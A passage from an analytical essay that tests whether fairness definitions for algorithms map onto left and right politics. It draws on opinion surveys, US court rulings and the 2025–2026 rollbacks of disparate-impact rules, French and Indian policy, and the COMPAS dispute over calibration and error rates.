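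Conservatives were more willing to let the algorithm use almost every kind of information. Each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale raised the average rating by 0.236 points, or about one point from end to end. The differences were largest for information about juvenile crimes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues connect this with the conservative tendency to explain outcomes by personal responsibility, which Lam also relies on.

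Conservatives, however, rated the use of race as somewhat fairer than liberals did, by 0.192 points per step, which is nearly the opposite of what the mapping suggests. If unawareness belonged to the right and affirmative action to the left, we might expect liberals to be more willing to let an algorithm use race.

This is probably because the question didn't say why the algorithm would use race. A liberal asked whether a bail algorithm should use race is likely to picture it raising the scores of Black defendants rather than correcting for biased policing. Conservatives were a little more permissive about nearly all the facts, not especially about race. All the political groups ranked the eight facts in almost the same order, and participants overall considered it unfair to use race, sex or age. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* also reports that people are generally averse to using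 race and sex in pretrial risk scores, but notes that excluding them can produce worse outcomes for minorities and women.

So most people want protected traits left out when they are told only about the inputs. This would be stronger support for unawareness if the participants had known about cases like the COMPAS score that overstates women's risk. Someone may object to using sex as an input because they assume it could only harm the group they have in mind.

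"Color blindness" can mean different things to different people. It can be a rule of procedure, under which a college ignores race regardless of how many students of each race it admits. It can also be an ideal about results, in which race no longer affects how people fare and the gaps between groups have narrowed. The rule resembles unawareness, and the ideal is closer to D ⊥ A.

Psychologists have proposed that people adopt whichever meaning of color blindness suits their aims. In one of their experiments, white participants with strong anti-egalitarian views shifted from the meaning about results to the meaning about procedure when they felt another group threatened their own. The procedural meaning lets people defend existing gaps by appealing to equality. Not everyone who favors blind rules has that motive, but two people who both say they believe in color blindness can want quite different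 admissions results at the same college.

### Employers who choose by race

Conservatives look less like defenders of blind rules in *When Is Discrimination Unfair?* (Kuhn and Osaki, 2022). In 2020, Kuhn and Osaki asked 642 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge employers who chose between a Black and a white applicant of equal quality and always hired the one of their own race.

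Each participant read four stories, which differed in the employer's reason and in the race of the rejected applicant. In some, the employer did not enjoy dealing with people of the other race, or feared losing customers who disliked doing so. In others, he believed that one race made worse employees, based on either a neighbor's remarks or reliable statistics from other businesses. Participants rated his decision from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and the economists converted the answers to a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral.

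Conservatives on average rated these decisions as slightly more fair than unfair, whatever the rejected applicant's race. Moderates and liberals were much more critical, and objected more when the rejected applicant was Black. Ratings on the left give Lam some support, since people there weighed the group's position as well as the individual's treatment. Conservatives' ratings conflict with unawareness, since a supporter of that rule should call every one of these decisions unfair.

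Many of those who approved said that the employer had to protect his sales or had a right to choose his own staff. As one participant put it, "Michael is free to hire whoever he wants." Kuhn and Osaki therefore suggest that most conservatives in the sample were defending employers' freedom to decide. That position is much closer to strict libertarianism than to any of Lam's four criteria, and a person can hold it while disliking what the employer did.

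The stories offer little evidence for the supremacism cell. White conservatives rated discrimination against Black applicants about 0.4 points fairer than discrimination against white ones, a gap that could quite easily be due to chance. Conservatives as a whole showed no such difference.

Kuhn and Osaki also tested an explanation much like Lam's, that conservatives treat the two races alike because they think Black and white Americans have roughly equal opportunities. On average, conservatives did believe something close to this, while liberals thought Black people had considerably less opportunity. If this belief explained the ratings, conservatives who shared the liberal view of opportunity should have judged discrimination against Black applicants as harshly as liberals did.

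Conservatives who said that Black people had "much less" opportunity still gave this discrimination an average rating of about +0.5, on the fair side of neutral. Moderates and liberals with the same belief strongly opposed it. Conservatives' beliefs about inequality did not help predict their judgment, which is a problem for any account that derives the rule from the belief. But the question was about opportunities in general, not about whether anyone's résumé was biased.

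Liberals and conservatives did share one form of race blindness, in how much an employer's reason for rejecting an applicant mattered to them. Respondents judged an employer more harshly for relying on a neighbor's gossip than on good statistics, and for acting on his own dislike than for accommodating his customers'. The penalty for the worse reason was 0.90 points when the applicant was Black and 0.95 when the applicant was white, and it differed little across political groups.

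It's not obvious how to reconcile these conservatives' views with those of the conservatives in Lima and colleagues' experiments, who disapproved of preferences in either direction. The scenarios may explain part of the difference, since the employer here owned his business and had a stated reason, whereas the hiring algorithm served several companies and its preferences were given no reason. The samples may also explain part of it. People on Mechanical Turk are younger and better educated than Americans in general, and in this survey the better-educated rated every kind of discrimination as fairer, whatever their politics, which Kuhn and Osaki had not expected. They reweighted their results to match the national population and found much the same pattern, but reweighting can't correct for differences in how people use a rating scale.

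### Choosing between formal criteria

None of these experiments asked anyone to choose a formula. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, did, with 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants considered the hiring of salespeople, an award for employees and an art prize for students, and picked the most suitable of four criteria for each:

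- **Equal numbers:** the same number of people from each group, however large the groups are.
- **Equal ratios:** equal selection rates, or D ⊥ A.
- **Equal opportunity:** the same selection rate among the qualified members of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** the same selection rate among the qualified members, and also among the unqualified ones.

If people are either qualified or not, equalized odds is D ⊥ A | W, the formula Lam assigns to the political right. Equal opportunity is the half of that condition that applies only to qualified people.

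In Sasaki and colleagues' survey, the most popular choice was equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, equal numbers in France, and equalized odds in China, though the Chinese answers varied with the scenario. Nationality made more difference than sex or religion. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the French result to affirmative action there, but acknowledge that equal numbers is the easiest criterion to understand and that some people may have answered at random. They did not ask about politics, so their survey can't show whether the American left and right chose differently. The differences between countries suggest that a scale built from American arguments may not fit other countries.

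Participants may have been confused by the questions. The researchers kept only those who answered at least half of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 284 of the 1,000 Americans and 241 of the 1,000 French. The English questionnaire, as printed in the paper, also uses the same words to explain equal ratios and equal numbers. If participants saw that text, their choices between those two criteria mean very little.

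Individuals' answers also varied between scenarios. Only 30 percent of the Americans chose the same criterion in all three. Random choices among four options would produce about 6 percent, so people did have some settled preferences. But if a political outlook committed people to one criterion, one would expect more of them to choose consistently, especially between hiring and the employee award, which both concerned men and women in sales. Only 44 percent of the Americans made the same choice in those two scenarios.

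Smaller American studies differ on which criterion people like best. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) reports that equal selection rates best matched people's judgments about predictions of crime and skin cancer. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that people judging loans tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which takes account of how likely each applicant is to repay, but also found some support for the principle of affirmative action. In a bail experiment, 502 online workers tended to think that equalizing false alarms between racial groups, ProPublica's concern about COMPAS, was more important than equalizing accuracy, though a sizable minority strongly preferred the opposite.

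These studies asked different questions about different decisions, so their results don't show general support for one party's idea of fairness. People's answers also depend partly on how much accuracy is lost by meeting a criterion. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) offered Americans a choice between algorithms that ignore protected attributes and algorithms that reduce the gaps between groups but predict less accurately. Support for reducing the gaps fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. Someone might therefore choose the left's criterion when it lowers accuracy by one percent but the right's when the loss would be ten percent, without any change in their politics or their beliefs about what caused the gap.

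People's preferences also depend on more than the size of the trade-off. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues asked people about online advertising for GetCalFresh, a service that helps people apply for food aid. Enrolling the most people for the money might mean reaching too few Spanish speakers. Their paper, *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, reports broad support for reaching Spanish speakers in proportion to their numbers, even if fewer people enrolled in total. In the study of crime and cancer predictions, by contrast, participants gave accuracy more weight than equality when the stakes were high.

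## Parties, courts and voters on group-blind and group-conscious rules

American politics since 2023 fits the mapping better than the surveys do. Republican officials have tried to stop institutions from using race and regulators from penalizing neutral rules for their unequal effects. Democratic states and civil rights groups have mostly resisted both efforts.

### The admissions ruling and the 2025 order

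On June 29, 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The justices split by the party of the president who had appointed them, with the Republican appointees in the majority. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." In Lam's diagram, the Court removed the arrow A → D. A college may still give credit to an applicant who writes about overcoming racism, as long as it rewards the applicant's courage or determination and not their race.

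The ruling also fits Lam's legal table, which classifies reverse discrimination as disparate treatment. But that classification isn't especially right-wing in employment law. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), all nine justices agreed that a heterosexual woman who said she had lost out to gay colleagues did not have to meet a higher standard of proof than a minority plaintiff. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a Biden appointee, wrote the opinion.

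Lam's left column is a worse match for the policy the Court ended. Even before 2023, American colleges could not lawfully use race to equalize selection rates as a remedy for systemic racism. In his controlling opinion in *Bakke* (1978), Justice Lewis Powell rejected racial quotas and did not accept discrimination in society at large as a reason for preferences. He did accept the educational benefits of a diverse student body, and a majority of the Court adopted that reasoning in 2003. So for 45 years colleges defended affirmative action in court by citing diversity, a goal that Lam's diagrams leave out, even if some admissions staff also wanted to remedy racism.

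President Trump next addressed disparate impact in an executive order of April 23, 2025, the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He praised "a colorblind society" and equality of opportunity rather than equal outcomes. He also told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," arguing that fear of lawsuits pushes businesses into racial balancing. The order clearly illustrates Lam's claim that the right worries about the arrow A → D and the left about the effects of neutral rules.

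### Lending and hiring since the order

Few companies deliberately feed race into an algorithm, so disparate treatment by algorithm is hard to prove. Disparate impact has been the more useful legal check, but the agencies that applied it have been abandoning it.

The mapping fits lending most closely. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" and stated that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. It also barred lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to groups that lenders have underserved. Both changes fit the unawareness definition of fairness, since they let a lender ignore the gap that a race-blind algorithm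 produces but not use race to close it.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that the effects test dated from 1977. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its overhaul of Regulation B, most of them opposed, and the change took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

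In the new rule, the bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, so that it now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. This change has little to do with color blindness. Rouzer writes that the ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and advertising out of Black communities. A consistent supporter of group-blind rules could have wanted to keep the old ban.

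The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main federal enforcer in hiring. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its field offices in a memo of September 15, 2025 to close investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of that month. The commission also withdrew guidance on AI tools and disability law, and cut many of the statisticians and economists it would need for a case against a hiring algorithm. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that workers whose charges rested only on unintentional discrimination were to receive letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own.

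They can still do so because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact in employment, and no president can repeal a statute by order. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) notes that the memo and the order leave the case law intact. In May 2025 a federal judge in California preliminarily allowed older job applicants to proceed together in a suit claiming that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them.

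Title VI of the same act, which covers recipients of federal funds, gives disparate impact less protection. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, so liability for unintended effects depended on agency regulations. The Justice Department (2025) removed that liability from its own regulations on December 10, 2025, and the Department of Transportation has since done the same. HUD (2026), the housing department, proposed to do so in August 2026. HUD argues that a city or housing authority can't know whether its policies have unequal effects unless it investigates, so the threat of liability forces it to think about race. This is a stricter idea of blindness than Lam's, under which a bank that ignores race when it lends but later checks its results by race is still unaware.

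### New Jersey and Colorado

By contrast, New Jersey's civil rights division adopted detailed rules on December 15, 2025 on disparate impact in housing, lending, employment and other areas. The rules apply to résumé-screening algorithms, facial analysis software and programs that filter applicants by the hours they can work, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025).

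The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026, to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026). The association says that in home lending, the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and then requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory policy would have served its purpose. It argues that the safest response for lenders is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. It also objects to a provision under which an interest in diversity can justify a challenged practice. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote.

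So far Democrats and Republicans are where Lam would put them. Colorado is less tidy. In 2024 its Democratic legislature passed the first broad state law on AI, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" but exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, said that Colorado was advancing a "radical, far left worldview." (Lam assigns concern about disparate impact to the ordinary left. The Colorado law had nothing to do with lotteries.)

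Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. The new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also omits the bias audits and the diversity exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). It mainly requires companies to explain their systems, correct wrong data and offer human review. The bill passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it on May 14.

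These votes show that a party can give up a fairness rule for reasons unrelated to its view of inequality, such as the cost to business. They don't show that Colorado's Democrats now favor unawareness, because the state faced a federal lawsuit, Polis had been asking for changes for two years, and existing discrimination law still applies to algorithms.

### What disparate-impact law requires

Disparate-impact law does not require equal selection rates, as the case that established it shows, although the dispute over these rules can give the impression that it does.

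Before 1965, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina employed Black workers at its Dan River plant only in the labor department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in those other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing satisfactory work in the better-paid departments.

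In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, wrote that a requirement that excluded Black applicants had to be related to the job, whatever the employer's intent, and that the company had not shown that its requirements were. He also wrote that Title VII does not entitle anyone to a job simply because they belong to a minority.

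Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the act. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before, calling it a quota bill. The 1991 act passed the Senate 93 to 5. It also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex.

Suppose the invented college is an employer with an accurate test. Hiring 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2 would fail the four-fifths rule, so a rejected applicant could probably establish a disparate impact. The employer would answer that the test measures who can do the job. The employer would then win, and the hiring rates would stay unequal, unless the applicant could point to another selection method that worked as well with a smaller gap.

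If the test scored group 2 ten points too low, the applicant would have a much better case. The 1991 act forbids adding ten points to every score from group 2, so the employer would have to find a better test. The legal theory Lam associates with the left would thus push the employer toward D ⊥ A | W, the formula he assigns to the right.

Trump's objection about incentives has some force. Proving that a test is valid costs money, and an employer might find it cheaper to balance its hiring by race to avoid complaints. New Haven, Connecticut, did something close to this in 2004, when it threw out the results of its fire department's promotion exams. White candidates had passed the captain's exam at a rate of 64 percent, and Black and Hispanic candidates at 37.5 percent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate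 treatment, which the city could have justified only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

Algorithms make the problem harder because a company can easily produce many versions of a model. Suppose a bank has two credit models that predict default equally well, and neither uses race. Out of 100 applicants from each of two racial groups, the first model approves 60 from one group and 40 from the other, while the second approves 55 and 45. The bank chooses the second because the gap in approvals is smaller.

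Every applicant then faces a race-blind rule, so Lam's diagram has no arrow A → D, but race affected which rule the bank chose. Some opponents of racial preferences will see nothing wrong, since the bank holds everyone to the same standard and loses no accuracy. Others will say that some people in group 1 lost their loans because the bank was counting by race. If the second model were slightly less accurate, the bank would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) says that how strong to make such a correction is a question of values that needs political debate. He recalls a 2017 warning by Solon Barocas that many efforts at algorithmic fairness might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

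### Nixon's hiring goals and California's voters

The parties have not always divided over group-conscious rules as they do now. In June 1969 Richard Nixon's Labor Department issued the revised Philadelphia Plan, which required builders with large federal contracts in the city to set goals for hiring minority workers in six skilled trades. For ironworkers, the target range rose from 5–9 percent in 1970 to 22–26 percent in 1973. When opponents in Congress tried to block the plan that December, House Republicans backed Nixon 124 to 41, and Democrats opposed him 115 to 84.

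Nixon's motives were probably mixed. The plan set labor unions against civil rights groups, both of which tended to support Democrats, and by 1972 he was campaigning against quotas. But by then his administration had done more than any before it to make numerical hiring goals part of federal policy. In July 1973, Nixon also approved parts of the Justice Department's rules on discriminatory effects, an approval that Trump's 2025 order revoked.

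California is the clearest case of left-wing voters declining to support the left's group-conscious rule. In November 2020, voters there rejected Proposition 16, which would have repealed the state's 1996 ban on racial and sex preferences, by 57 percent to 43. The proposition received about 7.2 million votes, and Joe Biden about 11.1 million on the same ballot. Even if every supporter of the proposition also voted for Biden, more than a third of his voters did not support it. Some of them left the question blank, and a few may have misunderstood it, but those explanations can't account for nearly four million people.

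National polls show a similar division among Democrats, though the results depend heavily on the question. In early 2019 the Pew Research Center asked whether race should be a major factor, a minor factor or not a factor in college admissions, and 85 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats said it should not be a factor. In spring 2023 Pew asked whether people approved of selective colleges considering race in order to increase diversity. Among Democrats, 54 percent approved and 29 percent disapproved, while among Republicans, 14 percent approved and 74 percent disapproved. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but the later question also gave a reason for considering race. Most Republicans opposed it under either wording, so unawareness fits the right considerably better than affirmative action fits the left.

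### Race-neutral plans with racial goals

Texas's top 10 percent law came from an alliance of Democrats and rural Republicans that Lam's table would not predict. In 1996 a federal court stopped the state's universities from using race in admissions. Democratic legislators, many of them Hispanic, then proposed guaranteed admission for the best students at every high school. Rural Republicans joined them because their constituents seldom got into the flagship campus in Austin. Governor George W. Bush signed the law in 1997.

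By 2004 the entering class at Austin was 4.5 percent Black and 16.9 percent Hispanic, compared with 4.1 and 14.5 percent in 1996, when the university still used race. By this measure the plan preserved diversity. But the state's Hispanic population was growing quickly, so a constant share of places would have meant a falling chance of admission for Hispanic applicants. The plan also depends on segregated high schools, since many of the Black and Hispanic students it admits come from schools where they are the majority.

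Its supporters knew this, so such a rule may not really be blind. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, thought that "only an ostrich" could regard the plan as unconscious of race, and saw no reason to prefer it to open affirmative action. Some conservatives agree that such rules aren't blind, but conclude that they should be rejected along with open affirmative action. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. The people choosing students did not know the applicants' race. The share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell from 73 to 54 percent, and a group of parents sued with help from the Pacific Legal Foundation, whose lawyers also represent the mortgage bankers in New Jersey. The parents lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear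 the case in 2024 over the objections of its two most conservative members, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

The parents objected to a neutral rule that burdened one group more than another, although they also argued that the school board had intended this effect. Anyone who knew only Lam's legal table would have expected the complaint to come from the left.

### Classification, subordination and division

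Legal scholars have a better vocabulary for these disputes. Under the *anticlassification* principle, the government should not sort people by race or sex, whether to help or to harm them. Under the *antisubordination* principle, it should not keep a historically oppressed group in an inferior position, whether by open classification or by a neutral rule. Supporters of both principles object to segregation. Anticlassificationists object equally to affirmative action, while antisubordinationists may welcome it and also worry about tests like Duke Power's.

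The two principles resemble Lam's middle columns, but they are about what the state may do to people, and neither depends on a belief about biased data.

In a 2003 article, Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel of Yale Law School disputed the usual story that American courts had simply chosen anticlassification. They argued that courts can't apply the principle until somebody decides what counts as a classification, and that judgments about subordination have influenced those decisions. In 1992, for example, police in Oneonta, New York, looking for a Black suspect, stopped and questioned more than 200 Black people. A federal appeals court held that the officers had not classified anyone by race, because they were following a victim's description. The officers plainly used race to decide whom to stop, so if the court was right, "do not classify" must mean something narrower than "do not use the protected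 attribute," and Lam's unawareness is not the rule that American judges apply.

The principles have also changed political sides. In the 1950s, lawyers for the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, argued that the Constitution forbade classification by race, while segregationists defended such classification. Color blindness was then a demand for radical change, and it became a reason to leave the remaining inequalities alone only after the laws had changed.

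In 2011 Siegel described a third position, which she called *antibalkanization*, in the opinions of moderate conservatives such as Powell, Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, who often held the deciding vote. Their main concern was social division. They thought extreme racial inequality could divide a country, but so could remedies that openly assigned benefits by race and left the losers feeling like mere members of a group.

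This explains votes by Kennedy that otherwise look erratic. In 2007 he voted against school districts that assigned individual pupils by race, but wrote that they could choose where to build schools, or draw attendance zones, with racial integration in mind. He wrote the *Ricci* opinion against New Haven, which had changed course after candidates had prepared for the exam. In 2015 he joined the four liberals to preserve disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while warning against racial quotas. He would presumably have accepted the Texas plan. The mapping has no place for someone who wants racial gaps to shrink but doesn't want the state to hand out places by race. That position has also lacked a majority on the Court since Kennedy retired in 2018.

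### France and India

In France, color blindness is as much a position of the left as of the right. The constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion," and many French people take this to mean that the state should not even record a citizen's race. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could collect objective facts such as a person's name or birthplace, but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. SOS Racisme, an antiracist group with close ties to the Socialist Party, had campaigned against ethnic statistics. Nicolas Sarkozy, the right-wing politician who became president that year, was on the other side and had spoken in favor of "positive discrimination."

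The French left has usually fought inequality by targeting help by place and income. In 1981 a Socialist government created priority education zones, which gave extra resources to schools in poor areas. Like the Texas plan, this policy helps disadvantaged minorities without naming them.

France does, however, have group-conscious rules for sex. A law passed under a Socialist-led government in 2000 required parties to run equal numbers of men and women in many elections, and one passed under Sarkozy in 2011 reserved 40 percent of seats on large companies' boards for each sex. French politicians on both the left and the right thus accept group-conscious rules for sex that few of them would accept for race, a difference that Lam's diagram doesn't show because it uses the letter A for both.

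The French approach also makes algorithms harder to audit. EU law forbids indirect racial discrimination in France, but a French bank that doesn't know its customers' race cannot calculate whether its decisions are independent of race (D ⊥ A). It has to use birthplaces, surnames or neighborhoods as proxies. Someone can oppose collecting racial data without believing that the bank's data are fair. They might fear how a government would use racial data, as French people who remember the Vichy regime's files on Jews may well do.

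India has gone furthest toward group-conscious rules. Its constitution permits reservations, or quotas in public jobs and education for disadvantaged castes and tribes. National quotas set aside 15 percent of places for the Scheduled Castes (formerly "untouchables"), 7.5 percent for the Scheduled Tribes and 27 percent for the Other Backward Classes. Parties argue about who should be included and how large the quotas should be, but hardly any major party proposes to abolish them, so voters who want unawareness have almost no party to support.

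In January 2019 the right-wing Hindu nationalist government of Narendra Modi added a quota of up to 10 percent for "economically weaker sections." The lower house passed the constitutional amendment by 323 votes to 3, with most of the opposition in favor. Families generally had to earn less than 800,000 rupees a year to qualify. People already covered by the caste and tribal quotas could not use the new one, so in practice it was for poor people from the higher castes.

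The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 2022 by 3 votes to 2. The majority reasoned that the excluded groups had quotas of their own. The dissenters thought it perverse to offer help for poverty while excluding some of the country's poorest people because of their caste. On Lam's scale, this quota looks like affirmative action if the protected attribute is income, but more like a benefit for groups that were already ahead if the attribute is caste.

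Modi's party had lost power in three states the month before and faced a national election that spring. Such electoral motives may explain more of the pattern than beliefs about data do. Nixon, too, had electoral reasons to favor hiring goals in 1969 and to attack quotas in 1972, and his theory of racial inequality probably changed little in between. Lam's two middle columns describe American party leaders reasonably well from about the Reagan years onward, and best since 2023 in arguments about race. They don't describe the House vote of 1969, and anyone who used them in France or India would often guess the wrong party.

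## Whether a fairness definition can express an ideology

Wrong guesses about parties might mean only that Lam assigned the labels to the wrong definitions. A more basic objection is that a mathematical condition cannot be left-wing or right-wing at all.

There is a good case that a fairness definition can express an ideology. Lam's figure of nearly two dozen fairness metrics comes from *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, a tutorial for computer scientists by Narayanan (2018). Narayanan argued that every definition carries values and that technical considerations cannot settle moral debates. He wanted researchers to welcome the variety of definitions and stop looking for the one true definition.

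Different definitions also serve different people. A defendant who will never reoffend wants a low chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, while a judge may care more about what share of people with high scores reoffend. *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), notes on the tutorial, lists three explanations Narayanan gave for why groups' recorded rates differ: measurement errors, historical prejudice and intrinsic differences. People on the left and right often disagree about which of these matters most, as Lam would expect.

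Somebody also has to decide how far to correct a disparity. In a later essay, Narayanan discusses how Amazon chose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had considered cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighborhood. The company could have kept the map as it was, closed the gap or closed half of it. Measurement can't determine how far a delivery company ought to remedy the effects of its country's history. The invented college faces the same choice between admitting 60 and 40, 55 and 45, or 50 from each group.

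This shows that fairness definitions involve values, but Lam needs to show that they express ideologies. A speed limit also involves values, since it trades lives against travel time, but you can't tell a socialist from a conservative by asking whether the limit should be 60 or 65. A definition expresses an ideology only if people who hold that ideology have a reason to prefer it that their opponents lack.

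### The criteria in the COMPAS dispute

The mapping does not accommodate equal error rates or calibration, the two criteria that made algorithmic fairness famous. ProPublica objected that COMPAS had unequal error rates across groups. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

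An invented court shows the difference. Its tool labels each defendant high-risk or low-risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| All defendants | 100, of whom 40 reoffend | 100, of whom 30 reoffend |

The labels are calibrated because, in both groups, 60 percent of high-risk defendants and 20 percent of low-risk defendants reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, the tool labels 20 of 60 in group 1 (33 percent) and 10 of 70 in group 2 (14 percent) as high-risk. Among people who do reoffend, it labels 75 percent in group 1 and 50 percent in group 2 as high-risk. Equal error rates, D ⊥ A | Y, would require both of these rates to be the same across the two groups.

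A short formula explains why the court can't simply fix this. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and t the share of its reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk. Then

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless the tool never raises a false alarm. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett study looser versions of the two criteria, under which a tool only has to come close to meeting each one.

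Equal error rates do not clearly belong to the left or the right. ProPublica and many civil rights groups used them to challenge racial inequality, which suggests the left. But the formula compares people with the same recorded outcome, much as the right's formula compares people of the same merit. A libertarian who distrusts the state's power to jail people also has reason to worry about false alarms. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in tools for pretrial decisions. Republicans held large majorities in both houses of the state legislature. The requirement never became law, and one bill is thin evidence, but it counts against calling the criterion left-wing.

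Calibration seems to fit the right better. The company defended COMPAS as calibrated, and ordinary prediction programs are often close to calibrated already, so requiring it would change little. In Lam's basic diagram, if the records measured merit perfectly, a score that ignored group membership would be calibrated. But a COMPAS score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, so it is not calibrated for women. The obvious fix is to take sex into account, but a supporter of calibration would then have to give up unawareness.

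Calibration also permits conduct that people of any politics might dislike. Suppose a bank studies each applicant from group 1 carefully but gives every applicant from group 2 that group's average score. The scores are calibrated, because group 2 as a whole repays at the rate its score predicts. But reliable borrowers in group 2 get lower scores than they deserve because the bank didn't bother to assess them individually.

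Lam says in the paper that he never meant his list of kinds of fairness to be complete. He could add two columns, but he would have trouble deciding where to put them. The mapping orders the positions by beliefs about which way the data are biased, and the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could agree completely about that. They disagreed about whether to compare people with the same outcome or people with the same score. Someone who thinks the records are biased has reason to distrust both criteria. According to the notes on the tutorial, Narayanan cautioned that COMPAS was unbiased only as a predictor of rearrest, which is not the same as reoffending.

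### Diagnostics, constraints and goals

A person can use a fairness metric without wanting any algorithm to satisfy it. A college might compare admission rates across racial groups as a diagnostic, to see whether something has gone wrong. It might impose equal rates as a constraint on its admissions algorithm. Or it might pursue equal rates as a goal by improving local schools, while its algorithm ignores race.

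Lam's table treats the criteria only as constraints on decisions. Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt argued in a textbook that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and that nobody should treat them as constraints. On that view, an unequal rate is a reason to investigate, both for a conservative who suspects a faulty test and for a liberal who suspects prejudice.

The textbook's chapter *A broader view of discrimination* discusses a study of Uber drivers that shows how this can work. Women earned 7 percent less per active hour than men, even though the algorithm that assigned trips ignored drivers' sex. The researchers, who were current and former Uber employees and their colleagues, attributed the gap to men having more experience on the platform, driving in more lucrative places and driving faster. They did not regard any of this as discrimination.

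The textbook argues that discrimination could explain the entire pay gap between male and female drivers. Women might leave the platform sooner because riders harass them, avoid lucrative areas because those areas are less safe, and drive more slowly because people penalize women who seem aggressive. The study had not tested whether harassment drove women away. The chapter adds that views on such questions split politically, which supports Lam, since both readings start from the same facts.

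But Uber could act without settling the argument. It could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach newcomers what experienced drivers know about where and when to work. A supporter of unawareness could accept all of these remedies, because none uses a driver's sex to assign trips.

Diagnostics are not entirely neutral, however. A company has to choose which gaps to look for, and someone who thinks the state should not record race, as many French people do, will object to the measurement itself. A diagnostic can also become a constraint once a penalty depends on it, as the four-fifths rule did for some vendors of hiring software. Still, checking a gap commits a manager only to the idea that it might need explaining, which most political outlooks allow.

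### Judging rules by their results

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject formal fairness criteria as a way to design algorithms. They argue for consequentialism, which means judging a policy by its effects on people. In their view, a college should decide how much it values academic preparation and a diverse class, then look for the policy that best serves those aims.

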